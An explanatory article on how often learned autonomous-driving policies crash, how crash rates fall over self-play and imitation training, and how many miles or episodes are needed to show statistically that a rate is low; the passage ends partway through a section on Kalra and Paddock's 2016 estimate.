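# How Often Learned Driving Policies Crash: Change over Training and the Estimation of Rare Crash Rates

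## What is the crash rate of a learned driving policy?

A driving policy is the rule that turns what a car observes into steering, braking and acceleration. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training program sets from recorded driving or practice in simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual inputs: camera images, laser and radar readings, the car's own motion, maps and route instructions. The output may be pedal and steering commands, or a short planned path that a simpler controller follows.

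The crash rate of a policy is the expected number of crashes of a stated severity per mile of driving. It depends on the roads and the definition of a crash as well as on the software, and changing either the roads or the definition can change the rate severalfold.

### How training produces a policy

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of what a human driver saw and did, until its actions match the driver's. The recordings only cover situations the human got into. If the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts a foot to the left, its next action is likely to be worse, because good drivers rarely drift and the recordings hold few examples of how to recover. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, starts from the resulting problem that low error on recorded data is necessary but not sufficient for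 good driving.

One remedy is to add demonstrations of recovery to the training data. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains the policy by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, copies of the same policy drive the other vehicles, so their driving improves as the policy does.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) took real traffic scenes published by the robotaxi company Waymo and had copies of one small network drive up to 64 vehicles in each. Each vehicle had nine seconds to reach the spot where its human driver had ended up. It gained 1 point for arriving and lost 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. At first the vehicles moved at random and crashed constantly. After a day of training on a single graphics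 processor, an average of 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided, across 10,000 scenes not used in training. For comparison, the top imitation-based entries in a 2024 contest for realistic simulated traffic collided in 5 to 6% of scenarios.

Each of those nine-second drives is an episode, meaning one simulated drive from a starting situation to its end. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a driving policy with its own crash rate.

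Measuring the crash rate takes a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what happens next. An open-loop test is easier to run, but it only compares the policy's planned path with what a human did, so the policy never has to deal with the results of its mistakes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop benchmark and a closed-loop one. But the open-loop benchmark covers only four seconds, and a deviation that is harmless over four seconds can grow into a failure over a route of several minutes. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of dangerous events in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62% of the time and a hand-written planner succeeded 81% of the time. In that test, better open-loop scores did not reliably bring better driving. Closed-loop scores are also noisy, and can change by about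 5 points when the same model is run again with different random seeds.

### The same policy on different roads

Take an imaginary policy that has 2.0 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.8 on freeways. Its overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by where it drives:

overall rate = (share of miles on streets × 2.0) + (share of miles on freeways × 0.8)

With 90% of its miles on city streets, the policy has 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.88 injury crashes per million miles. With 30% on city streets, the same policy, with unchanged weights, has 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.16, which is 38% lower.

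Differences in where policies drive can also make the safer of two policies look worse. A second policy with rates of 1.8 on streets and 0.7 on freeways would be safer than the first on both. But its overall rate on the 90% city mix would be 1.69, higher than the first policy's 1.16 on its freeway-heavy mix. A crash rate therefore describes a policy together with a distribution of roads, traffic and weather, and is incomplete without that distribution.

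The gap in this example is realistic. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports that human drivers in five US metropolitan areas had injury-crash rates 1.7 to 2.8 times higher on surface streets (all roads other than freeways) than on freeways. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports a 7.5-fold difference in fatal crash rates between Memphis and Boston, the extremes among 50 urban areas. Weekend nights were 6.2 times as dangerous per mile as weekday daytime.

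These ratios come from human drivers and may not hold for a learned policy. Drunk drivers presumably cause some of the danger on a Saturday night. Alcohol doesn't impair a learned policy, but the policy shares the road with drunk drivers, so its crash rate probably also rises at night, by a different factor. A fair human benchmark therefore has to come from comparable roads.

On real roads, a robotaxi's crash rate also depends on the rest of the system, including its sensors, its maps, any backup software and the staff who support it. Its crash record therefore can't isolate the network's crash rate, as a simulation can.

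### Which crashes count

Minor bumps are common and deaths are rare, so the crash rate depends even more on the severity threshold than on the roads. The table gives 2022 crash rates for human drivers of US passenger vehicles on surface streets, from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). The rates count crashed vehicles.

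| Severity | Crashed vehicles per million miles | Miles per crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Any property damage or injury | 8.9 to 19.8 (estimates) | 50,000 to 112,000 |
| Police-reported | 4.10 | 244,000 |
| Any reported injury | 1.21 (1.76 after correction for unreported crashes) | 826,000 (568,000) |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 0.11 | 9.2 million |
| Death | 0.018 | 56 million |

The crash rate falls by a factor of 500 to 1,100 from the least severe crashes to fatal ones. A tester who sees many minor crashes in a million miles will most likely see no deaths, whether the policy is good or bad.

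The rates in the top row are the least certain. Many drivers never call the police after a minor crash, so these rates depend on the assumed share of unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, estimates from a survey that about 60% of crashes that damage only property go unreported, which gives a rate of 8.9. A study that put cameras and sensors in ordinary cars suggests 84%, which gives a rate of 19.8.

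Even the top row leaves out the lightest events. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision whenever the boxes representing two vehicles touch, with no damage required. On the road, US rules require operators of driverless cars to report an impact if it causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. Police databases have a higher threshold, which varies by state. The 2023 benchmarks give it as $1,000 of damage in California and $300 in Arizona.

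The mix of crash types also differs between serious and minor crashes. On the freeways that Scanlon and colleagues studied, front-to-rear collisions made up 45 to 53% of police-reported crash involvements but only 9 to 23% of fatal ones. A policy could therefore get very good at avoiding minor crashes and still prevent few fatal ones.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022 the United States had about 5.93 million police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.53 million vehicles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second rate is 78% higher because the average crash involves 1.78 vehicles.

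The crashed-vehicle rate is the right one to compare with a driverless fleet's crash rate. Waymo's safety data page explains why with an example. Two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, yet each driver crashed once in 100 miles. If a driverless car drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, its operator records one crash in 100 miles. Compared with 0.5, that rate makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though it crashed as often per mile as each of them did.

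This mistake is easy to make because official summaries count crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives totals that work out to 1.88 police-reported crashes, 0.51 non-fatal injury crashes and 0.011 fatal crashes per million miles. The 2023 benchmarks paper names five earlier publications that compare such crash-level rates with the vehicle-level rates of automated cars. The human benchmark in Cornelisse and colleagues, one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, also appears to be a crash-level figure, since it equals about 2.0 per million miles, close to NHTSA's 1.88.

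Deaths per mile are a separate unit from crashes per mile, because one crash can kill several people. The human death rate is falling, so a policy that only matched the human drivers of 2022 would now have a higher rate than human drivers do. The US rate fell from 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022 to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, and then to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, compared with 1.05 a year earlier.

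### From a rate to a count, and back

A rate is an expectation, while a test produces a count, and chance separates the two. The standard model for crashes on the road is the Poisson distribution. It assumes that crashes happen independently of one another and at a constant rate. If the rate is λ crashes per mile and the car drives m miles, the expected count is λm, and the probability of seeing exactly k crashes is

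P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

The standard deviation of the crash count, its typical scatter around the expected count, is the square root of λm. A fleet only as safe as average human drivers, whose corrected injury crash rate is 1.76 per million miles, would have about a 17% chance (e^(−1.76)) of driving its first million miles without an injury crash. Over ten million miles, it would have 17.6 injury crashes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Because chance alone can change the count this much, the count needs a confidence interval, a range of rates that fit it reasonably well.

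Simulated tests usually come in episodes, and there the natural model is the binomial distribution. If each of n independent episodes ends in a crash with probability p, the expected number of crashes is np, and

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

With p = 0.44%, the expected number of crashes in 10,000 independent episodes is 44, with a standard deviation of about 7. When p is this small, the binomial distribution is almost identical to a Poisson distribution with mean np, so either works.

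Comparing a simulated policy with human drivers requires converting episodes into miles. If 0.44% is the chance that a given vehicle collides during its nine-second episode, and its average speed is 25 mph, then it covers 25 × 9/3,600 = 0.0625 miles per episode. Dividing 0.0044 by 0.0625 gives 0.07 collisions per mile, or one every 14 miles. At 40 mph, the same risk would be spread over 0.1 miles, giving one collision every 23 miles. A tester who logs the actual miles can avoid assuming a speed.

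Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human crash rate of one per 24,800 km (about 15,400 miles) in San Francisco, a hard place to drive. The simulated policy collides roughly a thousand times as often. The comparison is crude because the simulator counts every touch and its scenes aren't a sample of ordinary San Francisco driving, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of a thousand.

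To match the San Francisco rate at 25 mph, a policy could crash in only about one of every 250,000 nine-second episodes. To match the fatal rate in the table, it could have a fatal crash in only about one of every 890 million episodes.

### When the models fail

Crashes are not always independent. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so a storm or a badly marked construction site can cause many of them to crash in the same week. Crash counts then vary more than a Poisson model predicts. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles in a season, and its crash rate is equally likely to be 0.5 per million miles (a mild season) or 1.5 (a harsh one). The expected count is 20. A Poisson model with the average rate gives a standard deviation of 4.5, but the actual standard deviation is about 11, so an analyst who relied on the model would be much too confident in the result. Similarly, ten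 thousand simulated runs of the same hundred starting situations can give a good estimate of the crash rate in those situations but a much less reliable one for driving in general.

The rate also changes over time because developers keep changing the software. Suppose one version drives 8 million miles at 2.0 crashes per million, and its replacement drives 2 million at 0.5. The expected number of crashes is 16 for the first and 1 for the second, for a combined rate of 1.7 per million miles. If crashes are otherwise independent, the total still follows a Poisson distribution, so the total alone doesn't reveal that the rate changed. But the combined rate matches neither version's, and it is more than three times the rate of the version now on the road. If the update had instead made the car worse, the combined rate would have understated the new version's rate.

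A fleet's combined crash rate will probably also fall when it expands from city streets onto freeways, even if its driving hasn't improved. Analysts can calculate a separate rate for each software version and type of road, but each rate is then based on fewer crashes and is less certain.

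## How does the crash rate change during training?

In the published self-play experiments, the crash rate falls steeply at first and then flattens. The first hours of training remove the crudest mistakes. The remaining crashes come from many different rare situations, so reducing the rate further takes much more training.

### A day on one graphics processor

The self-play policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained in 2025 had a collision rate of 0.38% on its training scenes and 0.44% on unseen scenes. Each figure is an average over 10,000 scenes. The rate varied between scenes with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so each average has a standard error of about 0.03 points, and chance could easily produce the gap of 0.06 points. The policy had therefore learned driving skills that carry over to new scenes, at least of this kind, and had not just memorised its training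 set.

Policies needed enough variety in their training scenes to perform as well on test scenes. The researchers trained separate policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes, and found no significant gap between training and test performance with 10,000 or more.

The headline rate makes the policy look somewhat safer than it is, because many of the vehicles start next to their goals and only have to stay put. Among vehicles that had to drive more than two metres, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. This collision rate is equivalent to about one collision per half hour of driving, in scenes without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

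The run covered about 2 billion simulated steps in 24 hours, and the collision rate was still falling slowly in the last four hours. At the end of the run, at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal in 896 of the 10,000 test scenes, and almost all of those scenes had only one such failure. Collisions were most common at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds, where one driver has to make room for another.

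A curve can flatten near the end of a run before the method has reached its limit, because developers often shrink the size of each adjustment to the network towards zero as the run ends. This slows learning no matter how much the policy still has to learn. Training separate policies from scratch with different amounts of data or computing power is more informative.

### More training scenes

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, made that comparison for the number of training scenes. Their policies trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in PufferDrive, a fast simulator. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

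For a hard test, the researchers took 10,000 scenes not used in training and picked the 200 in which the test car's recorded path crossed other paths most often. Each policy drove each scene ten times, giving 2,000 episodes. In one version, the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that keeps each vehicle a safe distance behind the one ahead. In the other, the vehicles replayed the recorded movements of real road users and couldn't react to the policy's car. A collision counted as at-fault if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

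| Training scenes | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic | All collisions, IDM traffic | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% | 4.9% |

With IDM traffic, going from 100 to 1,000 training scenes cut at-fault collisions fivefold, but going from there to 50,000 cut them by only a third. The rise at the end from 3.2% to 3.8%, or from about 64 to 76 collisions, could be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger than it would be for independent runs, because each policy drove every test scene ten times. The rate of all collisions kept falling, so the policy may still have been improving.

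These policies used no human driving data. The same researchers also trained policies with a penalty for straying from a simple imitation policy fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. On 10,000 ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, the penalty cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%.

Training with human data reduced severe crashes by a larger factor than mild ones. In a comparison of one policy of each kind, the policy trained without human data had 213 at-fault collisions, of which 23.3% (about 50) changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph. The policy trained with human data had 62, of which 2.0% (about one) were that severe. One collision is too few to tell how large the reduction in severe crashes was, but the comparison shows that a training change can affect severe and minor crashes by different factors.

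### Gigaflow's 17.5 years between incidents

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. Its simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run took under ten days on eight graphics processors and covered a trillion steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving. In the final test, the policy averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million km between incidents. An incident was any collision or any departure from the road, however slight.

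The vehicles learned different skills at very different points in training. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward and avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 10 billion, they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion, they all got through in each of 100 runs. They needed the full trillion steps to handle a harder scene, in which three streams of traffic merge without traffic lights.

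The conditions of the final test were gentler than those of training:

- Each world had 50 vehicles, all driven by copies of the policy on its most cautious settings.
- The policy made about 15 decisions a second, compared with about 3 in training.
- The researchers removed the random noise in the vehicles' movements, kept the vehicles apart at the start and used ordinary traffic-light timing.
- Each vehicle appeared 10 cm larger on each side than it was, which gave the policy a safety margin.

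The precision of the 17.5-year figure depends on how many incidents it is based on. If there were 10, the test covered 175 years of driving, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 9.5 to 36 years. If there were 100, the interval is 14 to 22 years. Either test is feasible in simulation. Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour in training, and the test's shorter time steps would reduce that to about 9 years per hour, so 10 incidents would take less than a day.

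The test used ten-minute episodes, so 17.5 years between incidents is one incident per 920,000 episodes. That interval is about 300,000 times as long as the half hour between collisions for the 2025 policy of Cornelisse and colleagues, although Gigaflow's training run had only 500 times as many steps. The two policies were trained differently, and their tests differed even more, so we can't conclude from these two points that the crash rate falls with the square of the number of training steps.

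The Gigaflow policy's measured crash rate depends heavily on the test. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded Waymo scenes, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second episodes, or about one per half hour of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the policy's car. Another 78 episodes began with the car already overlapping something, usually a pedestrian. They considered the remaining 5 collisions avoidable and the policy's fault, a rate of one per 20 hours. These judgements of fault are the developers' own, and even one collision per 20 hours is thousands of times the rate in self-play, partly because the traffic in Waymax was unfamiliar to the policy.

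The researchers developing Gigaflow also found that, at such low crash rates, bugs too rare to notice early on came to cause most of the remaining collisions. Most of the remaining departures from the road happened at gaps in the digital map, some less than a millimetre wide. They repeatedly trained policies to a low crash rate, watched videos of the failures and fixed the simulator. Part of the measured improvement from such work therefore comes from fixing the simulator, and a policy's crash rate can't be known more accurately than the rate of false crashes caused by bugs.

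Other developers have found the result hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used ideas from Gigaflow to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies fell short of Gigaflow on Waymax and on benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. The paper lists several likely causes, including that the policies disregarded stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, and names scale as one of the main remaining challenges.

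### How errors compound in imitation learning

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a bound on the harm done when an imitation policy drifts outside its recordings. Suppose that, in situations the human driver gets into, the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each decision. Suppose also that a bad decision costs at most 1. Over a drive of T decisions, the policy's expected cost is then at most

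human driver's cost + ε × T²

The T² comes from multiplying two factors of T. The first mistake can come at any of the T decisions, so the chance of making one is at most εT. After it, the car may be somewhere no human driver went, and nothing guarantees that any later decision is good, so one mistake can lead to as many as T bad decisions.

At ten decisions a second, a nine-second episode has T = 90. With ε = 0.1%, the bound is 0.001 × 90² = 8.1 bad decisions. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 0.09. Over a full minute, T is 600 and the two numbers are 360 and 0.6. The bound describes the worst case. A policy that usually recovers from a small drift makes far fewer bad decisions, and their expected number grows roughly in proportion to T.

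The imitation policies in the 2026 paper by Cornelisse and colleagues show the effect. The best one learned from 30 hours of human driving, and about 95% of its predictions on recorded data were very close to the human's action. When it controlled the car in replayed traffic, it failed in 33% of nine-second episodes, by colliding, leaving the road or not reaching the goal.

Prediction loss, the error that imitation training minimises, fell along with these failures, but not in proportion. Increasing the human data from about 10 to 30 minutes cut the loss by two thirds and the failure rate from 76% to 63%. Increasing it from 3 to 30 hours cut the loss by less than a quarter, but the failure rate still fell from 46% to 33%. The loss alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which increase improved the driving more.

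Larger imitation models do keep improving with data. The researchers also tested SMART, a model that predicts the next movement of each road user much as a language model predicts the next word. In replayed traffic, with 10,000 test scenes, its at-fault collision rate fell as follows:

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% |
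| 30 hours | 3.3% |
| 52 days | 1.6% |

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 Waymo study, found a similar pattern at a much larger scale. In models trained on up to 500,000 hours of driving data, prediction loss fell as a power of the computing used in training, and closed-loop results also improved. So more data does reduce closed-loop failures, although the loss is a poor predictor of how much.

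A policy can also learn from its own mistakes without reinforcement learning. In a method called DAgger, the learner drives, and an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared DAgger with plain imitation for a policy that drives from camera-like images. The expert was a smaller self-play policy with direct access to the positions of all the vehicles. In the self-play version of DAgger, the learner controlled every vehicle in the scene.

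Plain imitation and self-play DAgger were scored on 1,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic. The score was the completion rate minus the rates of collision and leaving the road. Plain imitation stopped improving at about 100 million steps. Self-play DAgger overtook it after 10 million steps and kept improving until training ended at about 150 million. Because the score combines three rates, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer collisions.

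On a separate benchmark made from reconstructed real scenes, the gain was smaller for a stronger network design, which scored 38.5 with self-play DAgger and 35.7 when trained on human driving. In the most hostile traffic, the self-play version did worse than the human-trained one. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play version often yielded to aggressive vehicles and got stuck. It also collided at lower speeds, averaging 1.95 metres per second compared with 5.27 for the human-trained version.

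### Why progress slows

Reinforcement learning requires failures to learn from, but a good policy rarely fails. If a policy crashes once in 100,000 episodes, then 100,000 training episodes will contain one crash on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

Crashes this rare barely change the average reward. With the 2025 penalty of 0.75 per collision, they lower it by 0.0000075 per episode. Suppose the policy also misses its goal, worth 1 point, in 0.2% of episodes. Over 100,000 episodes, chance variation in those misses alone gives the average a standard error of 0.00014. That is 19 times the effect of the crashes, so eliminating every crash would not detectably change the average reward.

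Training uses more than the average. Most of these systems train a second network, called the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. The training program then reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that Gigaflow's critic gave low values to situations such as taking a corner too fast or closing quickly on another vehicle. An action that leads to such a situation can get a negative advantage even if no crash follows. The policy can therefore learn from close calls too, although the critic first has to learn from crashes which situations are dangerous.

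But close calls also become rare as training goes on. Most of the experience is then orderly driving, in which the critic predicts the reward almost perfectly and the advantage is close to zero. In self-play, the other vehicles' mistakes provide plenty of practice in avoiding bad drivers early in training, but those mistakes also become rarer as the policy improves.

Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving, or 4.4 billion steps, per hour. At the rate measured in the test, one incident per 17.5 years, this would produce two or three incidents an hour. Training conditions are rougher than the test and produce more incidents, but the useful experience is still a tiny fraction of the total.

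### Making dangerous situations more common

The simplest remedy is to skip the uninformative steps. Gigaflow discards every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running estimate of the largest advantage, which removes about 80% of the data on average. Computing an update takes more computation than simulating a step, so this raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. It also seems to have improved the final policy. In experiments with about 30% of the computation used for the full training run, training without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on a CARLA benchmark, and the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. These results measure driving in general, so the filter's effect on the crash rate alone is less certain.

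Another option is to reintroduce bad drivers during training. In Gigaflow's training worlds, up to 5% of vehicles occasionally could not detect the others, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The policy couldn't identify these vehicles, so it had to leave room for mistakes by any vehicle.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, deliberately generated hard scenes by adding construction zones, crashed vehicles, parked trucks and pedestrians who cross mid-block to real road maps. The training program also samples stretches of driving in proportion to the size of their advantages, so it revisits surprising events many times and skips most routine ones.

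Oversampling alone would distort what the policy learns. For example, a policy trained mostly on jaywalkers might drive very slowly on every street. Wu and colleagues therefore give less weight to the stretches that the program picks more often, and strengthen this correction as training goes on. With full correction, a stretch picked ten times as often counts a tenth as much each time. The rare event then has its original influence on average, but the estimate of that influence is less noisy because it comes from many more examples.

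On nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving in four cities, the policy scored 99.02 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. Gigaflow had scored 98.4, and the imitation policies with a published score ranged from about 72 to 95. The lead over Gigaflow represents few crashes. The benchmark has 1,118 scenes, so if each scene with an at-fault collision scores zero, the two scores correspond to about 11 and 18 such scenes. The policies also differed in many ways besides the hard scenes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those scenes.

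Developers can also train an existing policy further on cases it handles badly. Cornelisse and colleagues edited 13 scenes to put the goals behind the vehicles, which was the case for fewer than 2% of vehicles in the training data. The share of vehicles reaching their goals dropped from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those 13 scenes brought the share back to 100%. Because they trained and tested on the same scenes, this is weak evidence that the policy would handle other U-turns, and a developer would also have to check that ordinary driving hadn't become worse.

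A curriculum would automate this choice by training the policy more on whatever is currently difficult for it. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) propose one as a next step, with scenes sampled according to their average advantage. They think it could help because vehicles in their nine-second scenes interact only occasionally, so the policy gets little practice at difficult coordination.

All these methods can multiply the number of useful failures. If a generator produces scenes in which the policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes instead of once in 100,000, 100,000 episodes contain 100 crashes to learn from instead of one. How much this helps on ordinary roads depends on how closely the generated crashes resemble the ones that happen there. The crash rate during such training is much higher than in normal driving, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in normal driving.

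### What a power law would imply

Researchers often summarise training curves with a power law:

crash rate = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, a is a constant, and the exponent b determines how fast the rate falls. Cutting the rate by a factor of R takes R^(1/b) times as much computation.

| Exponent b | Computing for a 10-fold reduction | Computing for a 1,000-fold reduction |
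|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.3 | about 2,200 times | 10 billion times |

The 2025 policy of Cornelisse and colleagues would need a roughly thousandfold reduction in its crash rate to match human drivers in San Francisco. With an exponent of 0.5, this would require a million processor-days of training instead of one, which would take 1,000 processors 2.7 years. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take the same 1,000 processors 27,000 years.

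The exponent therefore matters a lot, but it is hard to measure. The SMART figures illustrate this, though they vary the amount of data instead of computing. Between 10 minutes and 30 hours of data, the at-fault collision rate fell from 25.0% to 3.3%, which gives an exponent of 0.39. Extending that power law to 52 days predicts a rate of about 0.8%, but the measured rate was 1.6%, twice as high. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the last model was a different version with extra closed-loop training. But that training should have lowered the rate, since it cut the model's at-fault collision rate on the 200 hard scenes from 4.5% to 2.7%.

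The self-play results fit a power law even less well. In IDM traffic, the at-fault rate fell by a factor of 1.5 between 10 and 100 training scenes, then by a factor of 5 between 100 and 1,000. Extrapolating from the second drop alone would have given a rate of 1.2% at 10,000 scenes, but the actual rate was 3.2%.

A deeper problem is that a curve can approach a floor that isn't visible in the measured range. Suppose the true crash rate per episode is

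1% × C^(−0.5) + 0.01%

The second term is a floor, the rate of crashes that more training of the same kind doesn't prevent, perhaps because the policy can't see a hidden pedestrian. The total crash rate is 1.01% at C = 1 and 0.11% at C = 100. A test of 10,000 episodes at C = 100 would produce 11 crashes on average, compared with 10 if there were no floor, which is too small a difference to detect. A power law fitted to the two rates has an exponent of 0.48 and predicts a rate of 0.0013% at C = 1 million. The true rate there is 0.011%, more than eight times as high, and almost all of it comes from the floor.

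The Gigaflow policy's crash rate in Waymax has a floor of this kind. By the policy's developers' count, all but 5 of its 187 collisions there were unavoidable, so training could not bring the measured rate much below 0.4%. This floor comes from the simulator and makes the policy look worse than it is. If a simulator instead leaves out a real danger, such as ice or debris, the measured crash rate can keep falling after the rate on real roads has stopped improving.

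The errors can also go the other way, because a new method can shift the whole curve, as 30 minutes of human data did, and simulation keeps getting faster. The 2025 policy's training ran through about 2 billion steps a day on one processor, while Wu and colleagues report a speed equivalent to about 110 billion. A fitted power law describes one method with one simulator, over the measured range of crash rates. Within that range, it can help a developer decide whether a longer run is worth the money. Beyond it, the crashes that matter may have different causes from those in the fitted data, and individual checkpoints can get worse. The only reliable way to learn the finished policy's crash rate is therefore to test it.

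## How many miles does it take to show that a crash rate is low?

To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less often than human drivers, it has to drive about three times their average distance between crashes without crashing. That is under a million miles for police-reported crashes and more than 160 million for fatal ones. A crash during the test increases the required distance, and showing a small improvement in fatal crashes takes billions of miles.

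### A test without crashes

If a policy has a crash rate of r per mile and drives n miles, the Poisson formula gives the probability of no crashes as

P(0) = e^(−rn)

A crash-free test can't prove that the rate is zero, but it makes high rates implausible. The usual cutoff is the rate at which a crash-free test would be a 5% fluke:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and n ≈ 3.0 / r

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a crash rate is below one per N miles takes about 3N miles without a crash. For the 2022 human benchmarks of Scanlon and colleagues for surface streets, that means 730,000 miles without a police-reported crash, 2.5 million without a crash with a reported injury and 166 million without a fatal crash. The same rule applies to simulated episodes. Showing that a policy has fewer than one fatal crash per 890 million nine-second episodes takes about 2.7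 billion independent episodes without one.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) traces the same formula to ISO 21448, an international safety standard for driving systems, which uses it to set the length of a road test.

The 95% means that a policy exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would pass the test 5% of the time. A policy that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safer than the benchmark, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safer before the test.

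The crash-free test also fails many good policies. A policy with half the benchmark rate would average 1.5 crashes over the required distance, so it passes only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a policy needs a crash rate 93% below the benchmark.

### A test with crashes

When a test produces k crashes, the exact Poisson interval gives the range of rates that fit the count. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Both limits come from the chi-square distribution, which any spreadsheet can compute:

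lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2n

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2n

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability q. For k = 0, the lower limit is zero. The table gives the limits as expected numbers of crashes, so dividing them by the miles driven gives crash rates.

| Crashes in the test | 95% interval | Interval divided by the count | One-sided 95% upper limit |
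|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 4.74 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.4 | 0.48 to 1.84 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 118.1 |

The last column applies when the only question is whether the rate is below some benchmark. The whole 5% risk of error is then on one side, so the first entry is 3.00 instead of 3.69.

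If a policy has three injury crashes in 5 million miles, its estimated rate is 0.6 per million miles, about half the human rate of 1.21. But the interval runs from 0.12 to 1.75, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to 45% above it.

The intervals narrow slowly as crashes accumulate. A crash count with mean μ has a standard deviation of √μ, so its relative error is 1/√μ. Halving that error takes four times as many crashes, and so four times as many miles. After k crashes, the 95% margin is about 1.96/√k of the estimated rate, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 crashes.

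A safer policy drives more miles before reaching 96 crashes. If a policy's crash rate falls by a factor of ten, measuring the new rate with the same relative precision takes ten times as many miles.

### Kalra and Paddock's estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that a rate is below a benchmark if no failures occur, to estimate a rate to within 20%, and to show that a rate is 20% below the human one. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

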